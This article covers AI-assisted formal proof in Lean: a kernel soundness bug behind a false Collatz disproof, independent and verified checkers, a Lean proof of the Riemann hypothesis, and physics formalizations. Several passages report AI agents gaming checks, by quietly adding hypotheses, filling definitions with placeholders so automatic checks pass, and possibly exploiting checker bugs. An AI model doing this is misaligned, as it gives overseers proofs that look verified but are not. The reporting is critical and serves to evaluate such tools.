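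A simpler remedy is for agents to list every place where they depart from the paper. Scientific American reports that systems from the company Math, Inc., can detect and correct minor errors in papers while formalizing them, and a list would let authors make the same corrections in the text. A model can also compile the list afterwards. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages in OpenAI's paper, it took just over three minutes each time to identify the differences and point to the relevant code. But they had told it which passages they suspected, and they still had to check its answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

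## The false Collatz disproof and the Riemann hypothesis: can the checker be trusted?

When Nielsen objected to the Connes disproof and Bastounis and colleagues compared the Navier–Stokes proofs, they all assumed that Lean had checked the code correctly. But in July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an incorrect proof.

The proof was supposed to refute the Collatz conjecture. If a positive whole number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, repeating this step gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception, so a disproof would have been major news.

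### A proof of False

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) gives the timeline. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", a Lean project with no `sorry` that Kumar had produced with AI assistance. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that Lean uses for a contradiction. `False` should have no proof at all, because anyone who had one could derive everything else from it:

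```
theorem anything (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

This theorem is legitimate, since it only states what would follow from a proof of `False`. But once the kernel accepts such a proof, 2 + 2 = 5 follows in one step, and so do both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The project's disproof is therefore not evidence about Collatz sequences.

The Lean developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. A corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, came out the same day.

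The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which are types defined by the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or one more than another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type also appears inside an existing one, as in this definition of a tree:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Each tree is a node with a list of smaller trees below it, and the list can be empty. To check a nested definition, the kernel first rewrites it in a simpler form. In one unusual situation, the rewriting removed part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, so that part could contain nonsense.

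An honest author was very unlikely to run into this. The part of Lean that processes ordinary code checks the whole definition before passing it to the kernel, and it would have rejected the bad one. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could skip that check. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejected the idea. An attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on the rest of Lean.

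The comparator, which is meant for checking untrusted code, did not help because it passes the solution to the same kernel. According to the Lean release notes of July 28, 2026, the bug also worked through the comparator.

### Why the second checker missed it

The Collatz project had also passed nanoda, the external checker that Anthropic later used for Fermat's Last Theorem. Nanoda has its own code for nested types and checked the part that the kernel skipped. But the copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let through a particular kind of wrong expression, and the Collatz project had such an expression in that part.

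Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the project.

Two unrelated bugs came to light within days of each other, and one file used both. Kumar believes the timing was accidental but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that the bugs surfaced so close together because models strong enough to find them had only just become available.

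### The search for more bugs

Until 2026, soundness bugs in Lean were rare. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that the Lean developers became worried because AI models had become very good at finding bugs and were writing more and larger proofs. Some people wondered whether an agent might look for a bug in the checker if a proof was too hard to write.

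After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The system found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six changes. As with the Collatz bug, only a program that sent code directly to the kernel could exploit them. This time nanoda caught every one. De Moura published a second postmortem, about the search for soundness bugs, on August 24. Breitner recalls a short spike that summer in bugs discovered in the kernel, Lean's external checkers and other proof assistants.

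Other software around the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a very short "proof" of the theorem with the blue ticks that mark an accepted proof. While trying out GPT-5.6 on code review, Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in a basic function that extracts parts of a text. The function went wrong when the requested position was astronomically large. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as handling text, large numbers and memory. Ilunga stresses that it is not a soundness bug in the kernel. It affected every stable version up to Lean 4.33.1.

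### Do agents exploit bugs on their own?

In Xena, Buzzard writes that sceptics might argue that Lean's acceptance of a proof is very little evidence that the proof is correct. They would point out that Lean has had a soundness bug and could have more, and that AI systems "reward hack", meaning that they meet the test for success without doing the intended task. Buzzard doesn't draw the same conclusion, but the argument is one reason for his fourth question, whether a second checker agrees.

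The evidence so far doesn't support the worry that agents will try to exploit bugs in Lean on their own. Breitner wrote on December 3 that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He wrote this more than four months after the Collatz case, so he evidently doesn't count it as an exception.

One developer's experience can't show that agents never exploit kernel bugs, and an agent that did so might escape notice. But agents already have easier ways to satisfy a checker. When LeanMarathon's agents lacked the number theory needed for the unit-distance problem, they filled their definitions with placeholder values, and the code passed every automatic check. An agent that can choose its own definitions has little need for a kernel bug. Such bugs pose the greatest risk when people have fixed the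 statement in advance, because the agent can't make the task easier by changing it.

### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's design made a bug like the Collatz one more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that too much of Lean's mathematics is built into the part that everyone has to trust.

Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few principles of logic. Their developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from those principles, outside the kernel. This is hard work, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks. But if a developer makes a mistake, the kernel rejects a step and the construction fails, so the mistake can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has the rules for inductive types built in, so a bug in the code for those rules can make `False` provable.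 Paulson adds that Rocq has had soundness bugs for a similar reason, in its kernel's treatment of recursive functions.

Paulson's second criticism is of the proof term, the complete record of a proof that Lean keeps so that other programs can recheck it. HOL systems don't need one because they represent theorems as a special type of data that only the kernel's inference rules can create, and the programming language enforces this. Once the system has a theorem, it can discard the proof. Paulson knew of no case in which an external checker had found an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had just missed one too. He compares storing proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down.

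In a postmortem published two days later, De Moura drew the opposite conclusion about external checkers. The Collatz project passed only because it combined two different bugs in two programs, which is much harder than exploiting one. Proof terms also allow the kernel to run in a separate process from the code that produced the proof. According to Lean's presentation slides from June 2026, having several kernels also helps find bugs. When two kernels return different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug that its developers might never have found alone.

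OpenAI's search supports de Moura on this part of the argument. It found mistakes in the kernel that nanoda caught, and Paulson had said he didn't know of any such case. But people found these mistakes by looking for them, and nanoda had not exposed a false proof that somebody was relying on.

Paulson has the stronger case on the size of the kernel. Breitner thinks the theory behind nested types was always plausible, but he agrees that their implementation involves "hairy bookkeeping" where mistakes are more likely. The Lean developers have since begun to simplify the logic that the kernel implements. Breitner also wrote a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the expected rules, which is close to what Paulson recommends. Paulson advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version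 of HOL Light, but anyone who wants to use Mathlib can't easily follow that advice.

### How independent are the checkers?

A second checker adds little if it has the same bugs as the first. Lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Nanoda did not have the bug because its developer had written that part differently.

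The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares checkers by running them on the same test proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers. The tests included 97 invalid proofs, and nine checkers accepted at least one. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none.

These results are a good reason not to use just any external checker. They are weaker evidence that the checkers that passed have no bugs, because the tests come largely from known mistakes. For example, the developers added tests for the Collatz exploit after it happened. To rule out unknown mistakes, someone has to prove that a checker works.

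### A checker that comes with a proof

Carneiro has been working towards such a proof for lean4lean for years. In August the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to finish that part.

Breitner looked for a faster way. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory as it checked a proof. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, for example, it would have to prove that both stood for the same set. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up.

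Its successor, con-leche, relies on a single proof that covers every file the program could accept, rather than justifying each step while it runs. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof follows Carneiro's translation of Lean into set theory. Every type becomes a set, and everything of that type becomes a member of the set. A statement is also a type, so it becomes a set, and any proof of it becomes a member. `False` becomes the empty set. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, this translation works for all of them. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. So a programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz case can't make con-leche accept a contradiction.

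Con-leche is also fast. It executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, and it finishes in about 100 seconds when running eight tasks in parallel.

### What the consistency proof assumes

The proof assumes that the set theory in the translation is consistent. *Lean4Lean* describes the set theory in Carneiro's translation as standard set theory plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have studied inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, so this assumption is one of the smaller risks.

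The proof is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. But the Arena's test files include one named after con-leche, which apparently contains this development, and nanoda and several other checkers also accept it. For a kernel bug to matter, the proof would have to exploit it by accident, and the other checkers would have to accept the faulty proof too.

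Since Claude wrote the proof, people also need to check that the theorem matches its summary. This is the same question of statement fidelity that came up with a sporadic group, applied here to the word "consistent". The statement has to describe con-leche's actual checking procedure and a genuine translation into sets. If it does, Claude's proof requires no more trust than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

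A larger gap lies between the program that Claude proved correct and the one that runs. A compiler turns con-leche's Lean code into machine instructions, and the compiled program relies on Lean's runtime, where Ilunga's team found the fault. A mistake in the arithmetic for very large numbers, for example, could make con-leche give a wrong answer even though its algorithm is right.

To reduce this risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. If con-leche accepts a false proof because of a fault in Lean's compiler, con-ron will almost certainly reject it. But the two share a consistency theorem, so con-ron gives no protection against a mistake in that theorem's statement.

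### Rechecking with several kernels

In October, Lean 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a project's proofs as data and rechecks them with the official kernel in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other checkers (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, where the normal version might continue and give a wrong answer.

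Using several checkers is more than enough for honest proofs, since a mistaken argument would have to hit a different bug in each one by accident. An attacker would have a harder task than Kumar did, because one file would have to exploit a fault in every checker. Two of the checkers come with proofs that leave only their compilers, runtimes and assumptions open to attack. This protection depends on using current versions, as the outdated copy of nanoda showed.

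De Moura writes that the current method of exporting and rechecking proofs doesn't scale to the largest projects. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The Lean FRO is working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, five weeks after de Moura announced con-leche, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that there was no conventional paper. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean with a short announcement.

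Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes much of the announcement. Alpöge says he wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he led the collaboration to a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Other mathematicians could check very little from this description, so they had to rely almost entirely on the Lean code.

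The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. OpenAI's October release had shown only that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put it there, along with the theory of the zeta function. In slightly different notation, the statement is:

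```
import Mathlib

def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at z, and z is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of z is 1/2. Since k starts at 0, k + 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. The condition z ≠ 1 is only a precaution, because the value that Mathlib assigns to the function at 1 isn't 0.

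A reader who doubts that this version agrees with Mathlib's can have Lean check it:

```
theorem rh_iff : RH ↔ RiemannHypothesis :=
  ⟨fun h z h0 hk h1 => h z h0 (fun k hz => hk ⟨k, hz⟩) h1,
   fun h z h0 hk h1 => h z h0 (fun ⟨k, hz⟩ => hk k hz) h1⟩
```

The two lines of proof convert between "z differs from −2(k + 1) for every k" and Mathlib's wording, "there is no k for which z equals −2(k + 1)".

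This made statement fidelity unusually easy to judge. The classification of finite simple groups needed thousands of lines of AI-written definitions, but here people had written and reviewed everything in the statement more than a year before the proof existed. They could not have adapted the statement to make Alpöge's proof work.

### One day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the code on the day of the release, with Claude Code running the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the results up to 22:05 UTC that evening:

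| Check | Result by 22:05 UTC |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files |
| Nanoda | accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| Con-leche, newest version | accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4lean, file by file | accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |
| Con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to check the proof |
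| Comparator with Lean's own kernel | still running |

The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. The code proves four theorems besides the Riemann hypothesis. One extends the result to all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

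The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof rather than rejecting it, because they don't support one kind of inductive type that it uses. A checker should decline a proof it can't handle instead of giving a verdict. The newest con-leche supports that kind of type. Breitner extends con-leche's consistency proof when he changes its rules, and Sutherland ran con-leche in its verified mode, so changing the checker to accept this proof is less suspicious than it might look.

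Using several checkers also helped because Alpöge's project was built with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the fault that Ilunga's team found. Nanoda, written in Rust, does not use Lean's runtime, and the newest con-leche uses a later version of Lean without the fault.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained identical exported proofs. The announcement answers yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. Two separate tools, the comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. The announcement also lists con-ron among the checkers that accepted the proof, presumably in a newer version than the one that had declined it.

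In August, Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 500 GB of memory to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof is longer, but Sutherland published the exported proof as a file, which con-leche can check in under four minutes with about 50 GB of memory. The person checking doesn't have to compile or run any of Alpöge's code, or trust that the file came from it. If the file contains a valid proof of Mathlib's statement, the Riemann hypothesis is true wherever the file came from.

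The stored proof terms, which Paulson considers dead weight, were useful here. They allowed checkers that work in different ways to examine the same proof within a day, and they saved outsiders from having to rerun the original code. The drawback is size, since the unpacked file takes up more than 61 GB.

Williams writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right, but the bugs would also have to affect this particular proof, and the checkers share some assumptions, such as the consistency of the set theory behind Lean. Such an error is much less likely than a mistake in a long written proof that a few referees have read.

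A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced hours after Alpöge's, had to be checked in the usual, slower way. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the draft of about 900 pages without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through the draft four days after the announcement, when Williams's article appeared, although they had accepted Alpöge's theorem within a day, before understanding the argument.

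Sutherland was eager to start on that. In remarks to Scientific American quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), he called the proof a human triumph and said there was "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details". Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers and had not been recognized by the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose Millennium Prize Problems include the hypothesis. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas they could use elsewhere. According to Williams, the code was too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether this proof did.

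## The two-Higgs-doublet error: formal proof in the sciences

In March 2026, a check in Lean exposed a mistake in a 20-year-old standard reference on Higgs physics. Theorems in physics are usually about equations that may or may not describe nature, and Lean can check only what follows from those equations. A correct proof would settle the Riemann hypothesis, however, because it is about a function that mathematicians defined.

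Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath was adding well-known results to Physlib, a community library of physics in Lean. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) recalls that the work was meant to be a "tick-box exercise". Tooby-Smith chose a widely cited 2006 paper as the source because it was mathematical in style and seemed unlikely to contain an error.

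### The model and the published condition

In the Standard Model of particle physics, the Higgs field has two complex components, which form a doublet. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second doublet and predicts five Higgs particles instead of one. Some proposed extensions of the Standard Model, including the simplest supersymmetric one, need the second doublet.

The potential V gives the energy stored in the two doublets for each choice of their values. Physicists call V stable if it is bounded from below, meaning it never drops below some fixed number. Without such a limit, the fields would have no state of lowest energy. The most general V has 14 parameters, so a simple test for stability is valuable.

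*Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, a 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, describes the doublets with four real numbers. K₀ measures their total size, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ describe how they compare with each other. K₀ is never negative, and K₁² + K₂² + K₃² is at most K₀². If all four numbers are multiplied by t, the potential becomes tA + t²B, where A comes from the terms quadratic in the fields and B from the quartic terms.

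The original version of the paper claimed that V is stable exactly when, for every direction (a choice of proportions among the four numbers), either B is positive, or B is 0 and A is not negative. This condition guarantees that V has a lowest value along every direction.

### A potential with no lower limit

Tooby-Smith found a potential that passes this test and is still unstable. In terms of the four numbers, it is V = K₂ + (K₀ − K₁)², so A is K₂ and B is (K₀ − K₁)². B is 0 only when K₁ equals K₀, and then K₂ must also be 0 because K₁² + K₂² can't exceed K₀². Every direction therefore meets the published condition.

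Tooby-Smith's proof of instability uses trigonometric formulas, but a few whole numbers, with K₃ = 0, show the same thing:

| K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | V = K₂ + (K₀ − K₁)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −3 | −2 |
| 13 | 12 | −5 | −4 |
| 41 | 40 | −9 | −8 |
| 20,201 | 20,200 | −201 | −200 |

All four rows are allowed, since K₁² + K₂² equals K₀² in each, and similar rows make V as low as you like. Each row lies in a different direction. V has a lowest value in every direction, but no single lower bound holds for all directions, which testing one direction at a time can't detect.

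Tooby-Smith also proved a correct condition in Lean. It requires that B is never negative and that a single constant c satisfies A² ≤ 4cB in every direction where A is negative. In the table, B is always 1 while A² keeps growing, so no c is large enough.

The Lean code proves that the published condition holds for this potential and that the potential is unstable. Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper restates the condition in a form that is easier to calculate with. Tooby-Smith concludes that this theorem is false too, but did not formalize that step.

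### Consequences of the error

The mistake matters only in what Maniatis and colleagues call the marginal case, where A and B are both 0 in some direction. Such potentials lie on the border between stable and unstable ones. The error also does not affect the conclusions of the many physicists who judge stability by the quartic terms alone. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later results and names no later paper that fails because of it.

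Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper. The new version adds a condition for the marginal case that is equivalent to Tooby-Smith's, and they thank Tooby-Smith in a footnote for pointing out the omission.

AI agents had little to do with the discovery. Tooby-Smith reports no extensive use of AI and argues that this gives extra assurance about the code, because a person wrote and checked every definition and statement.

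To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, this was the first nontrivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. The paper was also one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalize, which led Tooby-Smith to worry that many others contain errors, though a single paper can't show how many. Another early project formalized the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information. The gap in the original proof was already known. Lean confirmed the corrected proof, and the formalization turned up only minor imprecisions.

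### Four parts of a scientific claim

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, separate the question of whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which Lean can answer, from the question of whether those assumptions suit the physical system. The two-Higgs-doublet model shows how much the second question covers:

- **Derivation.** Mathematics leads from the formula for V to a condition for stability. Lean can check this part.
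- **Modelling assumptions.** Nature may not have a second doublet. Maniatis and colleagues also work with the classical potential and leave out quantum corrections.
- **Data.** Experiments at the LEP collider ruled out charged Higgs particles of this kind lighter than about 84 protons. Lean can't tell whether the detectors worked.
- **Link between symbols and measurements.** Detectors record tracks and energies, and physicists have to infer from them what the parameters in V are.

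A short derivation shows how a proof can be right while its conclusion is physically wrong. School physics gives the kinetic energy of a particle with mass m and speed v as ½mv². Suppose an electron has kinetic energy 2mc², where c is the speed of light:

```
import Mathlib

theorem electron_speed (m v c E : ℝ)
    (hm : 0 < m) (hv : 0 < v) (hc : 0 < c)
    (newton : E = 1 / 2 * m * v ^ 2)
    (energy : E = 2 * m * c ^ 2) : v = 2 * c := by
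  have h : m * (v + 2 * c) * (v - 2 * c) = 0 := by
    linear_combination 2 * energy - 2 * newton
  have pos : 0 < m * (v + 2 * c) := by positivity
  have diff : v - 2 * c = 0 :=
    (mul_eq_zero.mp h).resolve_left pos.ne'
  linarith
```

The proof subtracts one energy equation from the other and factors the result. The factor m(v + 2c) is positive, so v − 2c must be 0, and Lean accepts the conclusion that the electron moves at twice the speed of light.

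The theorem is true, because it only states what follows if the kinetic energy is ½mv². That formula is an approximation for speeds far below c, the speed of light. An electron with this energy, about a million electronvolts, moves at 94% of c according to the relativistic formula. `#print axioms` would not reveal the problem, because the formula is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom.

Adding the correct measurement `v < c` as a hypothesis would not help, because the hypotheses would then contradict each other and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from them. The four variables are also plain real numbers, with no physical meaning or units attached, so Lean would not stop a user from entering the electron's total energy for E or mixing grams with joules.

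Writing a derivation in Lean forces authors to state assumptions they might otherwise leave out. An early project, *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022), mentions one such assumption, that a denominator is not 0, which written derivations often take for granted.

### Results that nobody can prove

Many accepted results in theoretical physics have no rigorous proof. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, works with one of them, the Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes the low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric theory of forces. Proving it from first principles would require rigorously constructing the theory, which would be a large part of solving another Millennium Prize Problem.

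Douglas instead formulates the physical reasoning as eight named assumptions and uses Lean to prove what follows from them in the simplest case. The assumptions appear as hypotheses in the theorem statements, where a reader can find them. Douglas uses Lean's `axiom` command only for known mathematics that the project has not yet proved. Krippendorf and colleagues also advise against introducing physics through axioms.

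Douglas proposes this method as a standard for AI-generated theory. Software can already catch wrong algebra, but Douglas thinks the typical error of an AI system is "a hallucinated assumption" presented as a derived result. Lean would require that assumption to be stated explicitly, so readers could judge a short list of assumptions instead of checking a long argument. Lean would still accept the assumption, however, so Douglas relies on outside reviewers and separate numerical calculations to judge the physical assumptions.

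### Hypotheses that agents add

An agent can save itself work by adding hypotheses to that list. If it could not derive v² = 4c² in the example above, it could assume the equation instead. The file would compile without a `sorry` or a new axiom, but the theorem would no longer show that the energy equations are enough.

Zhao and Yu (2026) report having this problem with AI coding assistants in *Formalizing CHSH Rigidity in Lean 4*. Their theorem is about an experiment in which two separated parties, Alice and Bob, each choose between two measurements. A score combines the correlations between their results. In classical physics it can't exceed 2, but quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83. According to the rigidity theorem, Alice and Bob can get close to this maximum only if they share something close to a standard entangled pair and make nearly the standard measurements.

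The model would sometimes "quietly add hypotheses to a lemma", which made the proof trivial. So Zhao and Yu decided to write each statement in Lean before anyone attempted a proof.

Zhao and Yu also found a gap in a 2012 paper by McKague, Yang and Scarani. The paper constructs an operator X from the sum of Bob's two measurements and an operator Z from their difference, and asserts that X and Z always anticommute (XZ = −ZX). But if the measurements are the same, their difference is 0, and the paper's convention for this case makes Z the identity, which commutes with everything.

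Zhao and Yu note that the score in their example is at most 2, so they propose closing the gap by assuming a score near the maximum. This assumption rules out the example, but Bob's measurements could still coincide on a part of the system that hardly affects the score. The gap does not affect their Lean proof, because it constructs Bob's operators differently.

### Forty-two hypotheses about a plasma

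Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, documents how far an agent can take this habit. The equations in the title describe a plasma, a gas of charged particles that collide and create the electric and magnetic fields they move in. Ilin asked Google's Gemini DeepThink which smooth states of such a plasma never change. Its answer, with a proof, was that the particles must be spread evenly, their velocities must follow the bell-shaped Maxwell distribution, the electric field must be 0, and the magnetic field must be constant.

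Claude Code turned the proof into 10,445 lines of Lean in ten days. Ilin supervised it for about 50 hours and wrote no code. The agent sent difficult lemmas to Aristotle, which proved 111 of 220 submissions and disproved 28. Ilin considers the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs, because they caught false statements early.

By the fourth day the main theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which the agent should have proved as lemmas. Ilin repeatedly told it to stop assuming them and wrote a rule that a `sorry` is better than an unnecessary hypothesis, because Lean flags only the `sorry`. Ilin also had an agent review the work as a hostile referee. The final theorem has 12 hypotheses, including the equations and conditions on how smooth the solution is and how quickly the number of particles falls at high velocities.

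One of the remaining conditions was wrong. The code required certain functions to be analytic, which is stricter than the infinite smoothness Ilin had intended. After the announcement, Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Mathlib, checked a single line and found this error. The correction made the theorem stronger, since two or three derivatives were enough. Gouëzel and others also suggested proving that the expected equilibrium satisfies all the hypotheses. The agent did so, which rules out a contradiction among them like the one between v = 2c and v < c.

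Ilin paid $200 for a subscription, though the later ICML version of the paper gives $325. At metered prices, the work would have cost about $6,300. The proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem is half as long, but the project's repository, *Clawristotle* (2026), lists 35 days and about $15,000 for it.

The plasma theorem assumes a periodic box, in which a particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. Applying it to a plasma inside a real container would take a further argument. A modelling assumption can sometimes be proved as a theorem. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) does this for a related equation, which physicists derive from the motion of many interacting particles, so the remaining assumptions are about the particles. The project also sets an acceptance test meant to catch a renamed `sorry` or an invented lemma that an agent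 cites as established.

### When the extra hypothesis was needed

An added hypothesis can also point to a real gap. A University of Washington graduate student describes such a case in UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*. The student had submitted a paper on computer arithmetic and wanted to check its theorems before responding to reviewers.

Rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. For example, 2.498 rounds to 2, but if you first round it to 2.50 and then to a whole number, you get 3. "Rounding to odd" avoids this. When a number lies between two possible values, the first step picks the one with an odd last digit, here 2.49, which then rounds correctly to 2. Several of the paper's theorems specify when this works for the number formats that computers use.

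Claude Opus 4.7 proved some of the theorems within an hour but added restrictions to others. The student told it to derive these restrictions from the paper's assumptions. After several failures, the agent produced a counterexample. The paper had not fully defined rounding to odd, and the agent had guessed wrongly in some corner cases. The student and a co-author completed the definition and excluded one format. A second counterexample, about formats with a precision of one digit, showed that a theorem did need an extra condition, but a weaker one than the agent's.

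The job took nearly two working days and more than 5,000 lines of Lean. The agent spent most of its time on problems with the definitions and corner cases. If the student had accepted the added restrictions, the theorems would have compiled sooner, but the faulty definition would have stayed in the paper.

Krippendorf and colleagues warn that a definition can also contain a hidden assumption. A theorem may be named after a physical law even though its proof only unfolds a definition that already contains the law. Such a theorem has no suspicious hypothesis, so a reader has to look up the definition to notice the problem.

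### Economic theory without Lean

Economic theory also consists largely of derivations, but less of it has been formalized for researchers to build on. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) considers machine-checked formalization not yet available in the field, although Krippendorf and colleagues mention EconCSLib, a Lean library for research in economics and computation. Koren's tools use other checks. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.8 proposes results, OpenAI's Codex tries to refute them, and numerical simulations run alongside. In another, several agents divide the work, and a reviewer must approve each result.

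Koren tried the tools on the single problem of how to use prices or transfers to discourage manipulation of university grades. The two rival models caught three false claims they had made themselves. In the other setup, the reviewer rejected a scheme that was supposed to reward honest grading, because the reward did not depend on what the grader knew. A single model working without an outside check produced the most polished text, but it was also the least verified.

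None of the three methods produced the kind of mechanism Koren had asked for, and Koren labels all the mathematics in the draft unverified. Lean could check whether a derivation is correct, but not whether students and teachers respond to incentives as the model assumes.

### Lean as a filter for scientific papers

Krippendorf and colleagues expect Lean proofs to become a common first check on papers in mathematical fields. But as of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from using Lean to filter AI-generated scientific papers. The closest evidence comes from human-written mathematics papers in Google's Formal Papers project.

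On December 8, the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger (2026) wrote that the project had found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in one of Zeilberger's papers, along with an easy fix. The lemma is correct. Zeilberger suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed the result. Although some of the Lean code was sloppy, Zeilberger would welcome such reports on future papers. This is one author's experience, but Zeilberger could confirm the mistake by comparing the report with the original argument.

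A filter for AI-generated science could reject a paper whose conclusion doesn't follow from its assumptions, but it could miss an invented measurement entered as one of those assumptions. Reviewers would still need the laboratory records, and someone might have to repeat the experiment.

### Which claims are within reach

Formal proof is most useful where people have defined the object of study themselves. A number format is defined entirely by its specification, so a theorem about rounding applies to every chip that follows the specification. Engineers have long used proof assistants to verify arithmetic in commercial processors. Krippendorf and colleagues also see good prospects in parts of theoretical physics with long or disputed derivations, such as quantum field theory and quantum information.

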